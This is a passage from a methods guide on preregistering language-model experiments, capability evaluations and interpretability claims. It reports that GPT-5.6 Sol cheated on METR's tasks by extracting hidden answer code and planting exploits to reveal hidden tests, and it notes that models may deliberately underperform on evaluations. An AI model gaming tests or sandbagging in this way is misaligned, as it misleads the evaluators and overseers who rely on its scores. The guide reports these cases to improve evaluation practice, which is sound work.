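Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is how much the true difference varies from question to question. The σ² terms are the random variation in single answers, and dividing by K, the number of answers per question, shrinks them. In Miller's illustration with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers per question could not lower it below about 6.6, because they don't reduce ω². Researchers who collect repeated answers should average them for each question before running the test.

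### Support, failure and inconclusive results

The decision rule stops the team from calling a weak result "suggestive" if it likes it and "null" if it doesn't. The constructed plan applies these rules to the 95% confidence interval for the rise (the opinion rate minus the control rate):

- **Support:** the whole interval is above zero.
- **Failure:** the interval includes zero or lies below it, and its upper end is below ten points.
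- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes both zero and ten points.

Every possible interval falls under exactly one rule. Three invented results for 300 questions show how they work:

| Changed in control | Changed with opinion | Changed in both | Rise in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 35 | 10 (4.3 to 15.7) | Support |
| 60 | 63 | 33 | 1 (−3.9 to 5.9) | Failure |
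| 60 | 75 | 31 | 5 (−0.6 to 10.6) | Inconclusive |

Failure here is evidence against a rise of ten points or more. There could still be a rise of three points, so the team has to argue in the plan that an effect that small wouldn't matter for its claim. An interval from one to eight points would count as support for a rise, though a smaller one than the team set out to detect.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, fixed the wording of the conclusions in advance. The experiment tested whether two models turn a verbal theory into more similar programs when it is written as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. The plan gave a separate sentence for the author to use after a supported result, an unsupported result or an invalid run. The plan put the validity check first, so that nobody could decide after seeing the numbers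 whether a technical fault invalidated the run.

One of these rules turned out to be too strict. The plan allowed the software to attempt each request only once, and a breach made the run invalid. In the second of two stages, three runs needed repeating after a local check timed out. Panossian still reports that stage as a valid run that failed to support the hypothesis, because the fault did not affect the data. That is reasonable, and the outcome was negative anyway, but the rule was supposed to prevent this kind of judgement. A fault should invalidate a run only if it could change the results.

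### Pilot work and staged plans

Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. She regards piloting as legitimate, but readers need this history because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to do best.

Picking the best of several wordings also inflates the expected effect. Suppose the team tries six wordings, each on its own 50 questions, and every wording truly changes 30% of answers. By chance, the best of the six will show about 38% on average. If the team plans for a rise from 20% to 38%, the formula gives fewer than 100 questions per condition, and the study will probably miss the real effect. The constructed plan therefore reports all six results and bases the sample size on a rise of ten points, the smallest that matters to the team.

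Sometimes a team can't complete the plan without data. Vaccaro allows a *staged plan*, in which researchers write down in advance how pilot results will change the design. In her example, they switch to harder items if accuracy is above 90% and lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy is below 20%.

The team in the constructed example doesn't know how often the model changes its answers in the control condition, so its first stage runs 100 separate questions in that condition only. If the model changes 20% of its answers or fewer, the main study uses 300 questions. If it changes more, the study uses 400, which is enough to detect a ten-point rise from any starting rate. The team sees no results from the opinion condition at this stage, so the number of questions can't depend on whether the difference looks promising.

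A longer project can register each stage separately. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) had 17 preregistered stages in 16 documents. The researchers could use what they learned in one stage to design the next, as long as they wrote the plan for each stage before running it.

### Registering a set of models and prompts

To support a claim about more than one model and one wording, the team could register three models and four wordings of the opinion, and promise to report all twelve versions. It then has to choose how to combine the results.

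The team could average the rise across the twelve versions for each question and test the 300 averages. This has good statistical power but can hide a reversal. For example, rises of 20 points in two models and a fall of 10 in the third still average 10. Alternatively, the team could require a significant rise in every version. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a real effect would pass all twelve tests only 7% of the time (0.8 to the twelfth power). The true figure would be higher because the tests share questions, but if they were independent, the team would need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of passing all twelve.

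Panossian's study shows that a demanding rule can make a negative result hard to interpret, even though a positive one would have been very convincing. Support required 108 separate criteria to pass, and 19 did. One measure moved in the predicted direction in the second stage (p = 0.001 in one of two analyses), but under the rule this did not count as support on its own. The study also had no positive control, a case with a known effect, to show that the set-up could detect one.

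For the constructed study, a sensible compromise would be to require a positive estimate in each of the three models and a significant average rise. If the team wanted to draw twelve separate conclusions, it would need to correct for twelve tests, for example with Holm's method, which *evalci* applies.

None of these rules would justify a claim about chat models in general, because the sample for that claim would be only three models. According to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have actual rates of 8–12% even with panels of 11 to 20 models.

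### Where to register the plan

A registration should let readers check what the plan contained and whether it existed before the data. OSF provides an outside record of both. According to a guide from WICSC (2025), a submitted registration remains a draft until the authors approve it or 48 hours pass. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) lists five OSF registrations, and the platform's log shows that one was approved after the researchers had accessed the data. The team should wait for approval before sending the first prompt.

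The AsPredicted platform uses a much shorter form, which OSF also offers as a template. The first question in *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* is whether any data exist yet, and a note discourages answering "yes". *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* shows how to fit a model experiment into the form's eight fields, with the prompts and decoding parameters under "conditions" and the rules for invalid outputs under "exclusions".

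Many machine-learning teams instead commit the plan to their own git repository and tag that version. Readers can check the content against the commit's hash, but the date comes from the team's computer, and the team can set it to any time or rewrite the history before publishing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls the git timestamp an "immutable mark", which is too strong for a repository the researchers control. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that models invent, more accurately describes its commit times as self-attested.

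A team that wants to keep its plan private can publish only the hash and release the file later, but the file must then match the hash exactly. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' manner drifts in long coding sessions, has hashes for 15 plan documents, but six of the review copies don't match because the researchers had replaced the author line. A hash that first appears in the finished paper also doesn't prove when the team froze the plan. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the only record of that date is in their private repository.

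An outside time-stamping service fills this gap by signing the hash together with the time. Panossian used one, along with three public calendar services. The sealed plan also specified that a future random number would determine how conditions were assigned. The number would come from a US government service that publishes a new one every minute. The seal is dated 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026 and the number appeared at 19:28, so nobody could have fitted the plan to the assignment.

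| Record | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OSF registration | Outside record; check the approval time | OSF keeps the registered text |
| AsPredicted | Outside time stamp | The platform keeps the answers to a short form |
| Tagged commit in the team's repository | The team's word, unless someone else recorded the commit | The hash shows whether the files match |
| Published hash of a sealed file | As reliable as the record of when the hash appeared | Readers can check it once the team releases the exact file |

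A team could also seal five plans and reveal only the one that worked. This is easier to spot with public registrations than with a list of unexplained hashes.

### Exploring first and registering afterwards

None of these records shows that the team hadn't already run the experiment. Both models in Panossian's study had been available for months, so even its elaborate seal can't rule out earlier trials with the same prompts. For this reason, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* concludes that ordinary preregistration can't safeguard this kind of research.

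Vaccaro's remedy of disclosing pilot work depends on the team's honesty. Using new questions in the registered run gives some protection against lucky results even if the team hides its earlier trials. Suppose the opinion has no effect and the team tries 40 wordings. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant rise by luck. If the team registers that wording and reruns it on the same questions at temperature zero, it will almost certainly get the same result. With 300 new questions, the chance of another significant rise is 2.5%. The team could prove that it had not seen the questions before by registering a large question bank and selecting the sample with a public random number published after registration.

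Testing on new questions doesn't stop researchers from selecting among real effects, though. A wording that does make the model give way will probably pass again, and readers still won't know about the other 39 wordings.

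## Writing the plan for an evaluation that informs a decision

An evaluation can determine whether a developer releases a model, a public body buys a system or a regulator intervenes. Its plan needs the same fields as the plan for a behavioural experiment, from the model version to the decision rule. But the evaluator may have a stake in the result, and a score on the wrong side of a threshold can cost someone a lot of money.

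A developer testing whether its model can carry out cyberattacks would usually prefer to find nothing, whereas a psychologist usually hopes to find an effect. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if the model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. With one attempt per task and no tools, the model completes 8%. With a code interpreter and ten attempts, it would complete 35%. If the developer registers the first set-up and follows the plan, it can truthfully report 8%, but the result is very poor evidence of safety.

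A team that tries 40 prompts and reports only the best result as the model's typical behaviour is p-hacking. But when the question is what a determined attacker could get the model to do, the evaluator should report the best result, because the attacker will try 40 prompts too. A plan for this kind of test therefore has to set a minimum effort, which could cover the number of attempts, the tools, the hours of specialist work and access to a version of the model without safeguards.

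The number of attempts strongly affects whether any of them succeed. If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 22% chance of all failing (0.97^50). An attacker who can make 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) made an early case for requiring developers to defend such choices. It describes the usual safety evaluation in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that it is probably safe.

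That inference depends on three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous ability arrives.

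They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts find the justifications inadequate, they want development of a high-risk system to stop. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, partly because evaluators can have more access to the model than the public does. They see no current way to justify the assumption of full elicitation for a model acting on its own, because the model may know routes to harm that people have missed or may deliberately underperform.

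Together, these positions imply that development should stop now wherever autonomous harm is a serious risk. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the requirement to publish the list, since doing so takes little effort and lets readers see what a low score depends on.

### PREP-Eval stage by stage

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-phase procedure with a place for such a list. It is aimed mainly at small and medium-sized teams that are building AI tools or fitting existing models into new products. The procedure has one registration at the end of the third phase and another at the end of the sixth.

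| Phase | What the evaluators do | Where they record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system, the criteria for success, the budget, the risks and the assumptions | First registration |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis | First registration |
| 3. Project plan | Set the stages and timetable, collect comments and register the plan | First registration |
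| 4. Data collection | Run any pilots, then collect and clean the data | Final report |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analyses and check their assumptions | Final report |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, explain deviations and file the report with the original plan | Final report |

In the first phase, evaluators separate the purpose of the project from its technical objectives. For example, the purpose might be to find out whether the new system is better, and an objective might be to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point. A team that starts from the measurement can precisely answer a question the decision-makers never asked. In the second phase, evaluators have to give a better reason for choosing a benchmark than its popularity.

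The team can make the registration public or, if the details are sensitive, share it only with a review board or another trusted party. Carro and colleagues also see outside comments as a defence against teams that run the study first and register it afterwards. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the design, a team that has already collected its data has to do the work again or explain why it won't. This works only if somebody comments, and Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive the registrations and manage the feedback.

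They consider deviations completely acceptable as long as the team can explain them clearly, which is lenient for an evaluator with an interest in the result. In the fifth phase, the team looks through the data before running the planned analyses, and may then revise the analysis plan or the criteria for excluding data. It has to document the reason, but it would protect readers better if it also reported the result under the original plan or criteria, as the *IatroBench* team did.

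Carro and colleagues say the protocol is most valuable for audits, external reviews and high-stakes decisions, and badly suited to very short timelines. But a test in the last week before a release is both high-stakes and rushed. Carro and colleagues also do not explain how to turn results into a deployment decision.

### A worked case: buying a face-recognition system

The six use cases that accompany the protocol show how to fill it in, but they can't show whether it improves evaluations, because five are reconstructions of published studies that predate it and the sixth is fictitious. The fictitious case is the most useful here because it concerns a purchasing decision.

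A country records people passing through its airports and railway stations. After a serious incident, and with a judge's warrant, police use a face-recognition system, A, to search the recordings for suspects. The authorities are considering a newer system, B, and commission an evaluation from two technical specialists and an ethicist, who have 18 weeks and $100,000.

The evaluators plan to draw 1,000 hours of video from the past year, at a random sample of sites, and take one snapshot per second. That makes 3.6 million snapshots, though the plan lists 360,000. They will search for 1,500 faces, some of people known to have passed through and some of people who should not appear. The set will include exactly ten faces from each of 150 groups, formed by combining three gender categories, five age bands and ten racial categories. The evaluators will run both systems with their default settings,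 so nobody can tune the one they favour.

For each system, the team will calculate five measures, both overall and for each of the 150 groups. These include sensitivity (the share of people present that the system finds) and specificity (the share of people absent that it correctly rules out). The evaluators spend the first week writing the plan and the next two collecting comments from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and technical experts. They register the plan on the organisation's public transparency portal.

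A careful reader of that plan could find serious problems before anyone spent the money. The team wants an error below 1% for every group. If a system's sensitivity is 90% and all ten people in a group are present in the video, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 9.5 percentage points

To reduce the standard error to one point, the team would need 900 people in each group, or 135,000 in total. Having millions of snapshots doesn't reduce this number, because repeated frames of the same person are not independent. The team could instead compare one characteristic at a time. With 500 people in each gender category, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, close to the target.

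The plan also has no correction for multiple comparisons. Five measures in 150 groups give 750 comparisons between A and B, so if the systems were equally good, the team could expect nearly 40 significant differences at the 5% level. The team would learn little from overall accuracy, another of the five measures, because most of the 1,500 people are absent from most snapshots, and a system that never recognised anyone would score close to 100%.

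The evaluators don't decide whether to buy B. This separates them from the commercial interest, but it lets the authorities see all 750 comparisons before choosing which ones matter. The authorities could prevent this by registering their own decision rule. For example, they might replace A only if B finds at least as many of the people present and has no higher rate of false matches for any gender, age band or racial category.

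### Which benchmarks a developer reports

When a developer publishes a system card, a document describing a new model and its test results, readers see a few results and don't know how many others there were. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash. They found very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks, whether they had run others and left them out, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. Where the cards gave a reason for choosing a benchmark, it was mostly the benchmark's popularity.

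This criticism doesn't show that any developer hid a bad result, but without the missing information, readers can't tell honest reporting from selective reporting. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, its model will come out ahead on about ten by chance. A table of only those ten would show the developer's model winning every comparison. With tests for dangerous abilities, developers would instead be tempted to leave out the benchmarks on which their model did well.

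A developer could rule this out by registering the full list of benchmarks before testing the final model and then reporting every result. The developer would still need to measure progress during training, so Carro and colleagues suggest naming one set of tests for development and another for the finished model. The registered benchmarks may still be flawed, and the developer may have to amend the list if someone finds errors in one of them.

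### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even with the model and tasks fixed, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

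GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
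|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. An evaluator with no fixed rule could have used the same runs to present the model as slightly behind its rivals or far ahead of them. METR's standard rule was to count cheating as failure, so readers can tell that 11.3 hours was the default result. METR also published the alternatives and said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

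METR's rule makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do. For a decision about danger, it is the least cautious of the three, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting every exploit as a success can overstate a model's ability, since finding a leaked answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have done the work. A better plan for a safety decision would require evaluators to close the loophole and rerun the task. It could also include a validity gate that blocks any estimate if too few long tasks remain. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so losing even a few would matter.

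METR still had to judge whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It concluded that the model did not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. That judgement may well be right, but it rested largely on evidence from outside the test, and OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores.

### The same model scores 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. It is the software that passes the task to the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

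In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models, because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It reports the Provider Adapter result separately, as a measure of how well a model does with its own developer's tools.

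Public comparisons often mixed scores from the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web had itself published without noting that the harnesses differed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

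OpenAI had objected to the original set-up before Astra's release. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

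The developer was arguing for a different test after a disappointing score, which is a reason for caution, but it had a good argument because customers use the model with those settings. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them. A plan should still name the model's reasoning effort and the condition that will supply the headline figure. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort settings, though some of that spread could be noise because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

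Even a published testing policy needs checking against what the testers did. ARC Prize tests leading models on its semi-private games and caps the cost of each run on them at $10,000, but every Astra run in its results table cost more than $17,000.

An evaluator that tests hacking ability with a minimal harness could badly underestimate how dangerous the model is. A minimal harness gives a fair comparison between developers, but a safety plan should use the strongest set-up that a capable attacker could build.

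### Safety-framework thresholds as advance commitments

Some developers have published advance commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm, and sets High and Critical thresholds that trigger safeguards. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

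This commits OpenAI to a description of danger without specifying a test for it. An evaluator would still have to decide how many systems count as "many", what makes a system "hardened" and how many attempts the model gets. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations or specify the responses to Critical thresholds.

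| | OpenAI's framework | A preregistered evaluation under PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Risk areas, thresholds in words and some of the responses | Methods, measures and analyses |
| Left open | Which tests to run and what score crosses the threshold | What the decision-maker does with the result |
| Who can change it | OpenAI | The evaluator, who explains each change while the original stays on record |
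| Who checks | OpenAI, with help from outside evaluators | Anyone with access to the registration, though nobody has to |

The two would work better together. A developer could keep its threshold in words and register, for each new model, the tests and scores it would accept as evidence that the model had or had not crossed it. It would also need a rule for unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which would be an inconclusive result in a preregistered test, and treated this as a reason for caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and suspended much of its work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard.

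So the threshold had some effect, even without a numerical test. But a company can rewrite its own commitment. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after that month's revision, OpenAI would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rewrite can make the rules stricter, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment. Still, a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can revise it when a model gets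 close.

Parts of what Barnett and Thiergart asked for have begun to appear. PREP-Eval includes a step for stating assumptions. Carro and colleagues cite recommendations from 2025 that treat preregistration as a gold standard for evaluations. They also cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute that it already uses preregistration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on input from external experts and on how the company approves changes.

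Outside reviewers are still far from having the power to stop development. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR understood that these teams were checking for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

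## Setting failure conditions for a claim about a model's internals

Researchers can test a claim about behaviour by running the model again. A claim about how the model produces that behaviour is harder to test, because different mechanisms can give the same answers. Suppose the professor team has confirmed that its model gives way more often to users who claim expertise, and now wants to know why. It finds an activation pattern that appears when the user claims to be a professor, calls it the "deference feature" and prints six conversations in which it is active. Readers can't tell whether the model uses this pattern when it gives way, or whether the team could have found an equally good pattern for a different explanation.

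### Why an explanation is easy to fit afterwards

Even a small model has many parts to choose from. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. If the team tested every head for a link with deference at the 5% level, it could expect about seven significant results by chance. The team would have even more choice if it looked for a circuit, a set of connected components that supposedly carries out a task, because the model has 32,491 connections.

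The team also has many methods to choose from. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much that choice matters for one well-studied task, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale fixed 15,840 combinations of published settings in advance and used them to search GPT-2 small for the circuit responsible. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

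Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two statements picked at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) mainly to its late layers. An analyst could have published whichever of these two accounts they preferred and defended the method.

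Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the statements still differed 27% of the time. These equal-sized circuits also agreed with each other more than random sets of connections did, so they contain some information. The study covers one small model and one task.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a published case in which two teams analysed the same task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were incompatible.

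Hand-picked examples make the problem worse. If the deference feature is active in 5,000 conversations, a researcher can probably find six that mention professors, whatever the feature represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a 2020 critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that attention heatmaps and pictures of individual components often help researchers build intuitions without giving them a falsifiable hypothesis.

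### Good scores from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds convincing learned concepts in it is unreliable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. To score a feature, another language model reads text that activates it, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict which words activate the feature. Researchers often take a high score as a sign that the feature is meaningful.

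Heap and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as trained and with their weights replaced by random numbers. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The test could still produce a bad score, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

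The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in the random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, though they accept that some features of trained models reflect learning. In a related result from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones on a test that used five features at a time.

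*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for most of the field's main methods. The title refers to a 2009 study where researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, so a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised network, but calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

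### From a story to a prediction

The professor team can do better by turning its explanation into a prediction about an intervention. It found its pattern by *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property from the model's activations. A probe can show that the model contains information about the user's claimed expertise, but that information may not affect whether the model gives way.

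To test whether the model uses the pattern, the team can try *ablation*, which means disabling or removing part of the network and measuring what changes. The team might predict that removing the pattern at layer 14 will make the model give way to professors less often. It could also try *patching*, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. Copying the pattern from a professor's conversation into an ordinary user's should make the model give way more often.

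The team has to choose layer 14 before it sees what the intervention does there. If it tried all 32 layers and reported the one that worked, it would be searching again. It could instead pick the layer where the probe is most accurate on a set of development questions, then run the intervention once on new questions.

Next, the team needs to state how large the effect must be. Suppose the model gives way to ordinary users 20% of the time and to professors 40% of the time. If the team claims that the pattern accounts for at least half of that gap, removing it should lower the professor rate by at least ten percentage points. Without a stated size, the team could claim success after a drop of one point if it tested enough questions to make the drop statistically significant.

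### A control that removes only the variable

Removing almost anything from a network will change its answers, so the team also has to show that the change depends on what the pattern represents. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measures this with a simple subtraction:

specificity = effect of the target intervention − effect of the matched control

The control should resemble the target as closely as possible except in the variable being tested. The professor team could find a control pattern by running the same procedure on the same activations with the labels "professor" and "ordinary user" shuffled. Any effect of removing that pattern would be unrelated to expertise.

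The choice of control can change whether the team's claim passes. Suppose removing the real pattern lowers the professor rate by 16 points, removing a random pattern lowers it by 2, and removing the shuffled-label pattern lowers it by 11. The claim passes against the random pattern, where specificity is 14 points, but fails against the shuffled-label pattern, where it is 5. The second comparison is fairer because fitting a pattern to the activations, even with shuffled labels, can pick out something that affects the model's behaviour in general.

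Eftekharizadeh found a similar gap in a real experiment. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert favoured a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. The models then explained their answers, and in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the model still used the expert's opinion internally while producing the explanation.

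| Evidence that the model uses the cue | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Other components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, and from a neutral text of the same length |
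| A pattern in the activations predicts the cue | The information is present but unused | A pattern fitted by the same procedure to shuffled cue labels |

The strongest-looking result came from the third kind of evidence. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern that predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95). Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random pattern of matching geometry in all three repeats. But a pattern fitted to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so only the remaining 24–39% could be specific to the cue. Eftekharizadeh did not accept the result as evidence that the model used the cue.

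A fourth model passed one of the tests. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass but pointed out that the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts. The test also changed both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer at the same time.

When a test fails, Eftekharizadeh's rule allows only the verdict "not established", because the model might use the cue in a way the intervention missed. This is sensible, since networks often have backup mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on a "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one researchers remove. But the rule also means that no result could count against the broad claim that models use the cue when they explain themselves. A failure condition therefore needs a narrower claim, such as that this pattern at layer 14 accounts for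 at least half of the gap.

### Validity gates and the inconclusive zone

An intervention can also produce the predicted result by breaking the model, since a model that can't write coherent answers will no longer defer to professors. The team could require the edited model to keep at least 95% of its normal accuracy on unrelated questions, and discard the test if accuracy falls below that. It could also discard the test unless the real edit and the control edit change the activations by similar amounts, which would have caught the problem with Eftekharizadeh's fourth model.

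A third gate could be to rerun the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy gives an equally good result, the method isn't detecting anything the model has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check for methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It calls the check necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass it and still be uninformative.

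The team also needs a rule for unclear results. It could calculate a 95% confidence interval for specificity and compare it with the ten-point threshold, as in these invented results:

| Specificity in points (95% interval) | Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (11 to 17) | Entirely above ten | Support |
| 5 (1 to 9) | Entirely below ten | Failure |
| 8 (3 to 13) | Includes ten | Inconclusive |

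In the second case, the pattern probably has some specific effect, since the interval is above zero. The team can report this as an exploratory finding, but its registered claim has failed.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) used a rule of this kind to test a geometric property of sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma. The result was the opposite of what the researchers had set out to show, and they could not redefine the prediction to fit it because the threshold was already fixed.

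The gap between the criteria for support and failure can also be too wide. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) predicted that longer reasoning would make language models worse at questions without settled answers. To count as support, the effect had to be negative with more than 95% probability and accuracy had to drop by more than six percentage points. The theory would fail only if the effect was positive with more than 95% probability. Accuracy dropped by 17.3 points, so the prediction passed. But even a very precise measurement of almost no effect would not have counted as a failure.

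The plan can also specify what happens after a failure. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) paired each possible outcome with a conclusion written in advance. All three tests in its first stage failed, and each failure determined part of the design of the next stage.

### A rule that a small model learned and lost

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed most of these steps in a study of a tiny model, with 11.5 million parameters, that they had trained themselves on web text. They tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", the model should continue with "she", but "he" is more common in the training text overall. By step 925 the model had learned the rule and got 94% of new test items right. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero on the same items, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. It continued to answer correctly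 after "Tom cried because", where the rule and the more common pronoun agree.

Li and Sreedhar's explanation is that the rule lost a competition with the general habit of writing "he", because web text supports the rule too rarely. The explanation makes predictions about behaviour, internal measurements and interventions on the training data. They registered 42 predictions in total, including these:

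| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule survives training on simple children's stories, which support it often, and is lost on web text | Passed |
| The model's internal preference switches from "she" to "he" when its answers collapse | Passed in the two runs with a valid measurement |
| The final preference has the predicted sign in every group of runs | Failed |
| Changing every "she" after a girl's name to "he" in the stories destroys the rule | Passed in all three runs |
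| Changing 64.5% of them destroys it | Unscoreable |
| Adding enough supporting sentences to the web text restores the rule | Failed |

The measure of internal preference was the average margin by which the log-probability of "she" exceeded that of "he" after girls' names. The first gate required this margin to reach 0.5 at some point in training, meaning that "she" was on average about 1.6 times as likely as "he". If the model had never clearly preferred "she", it would make little sense to ask when it lost the preference. One of the three main web runs failed this gate.

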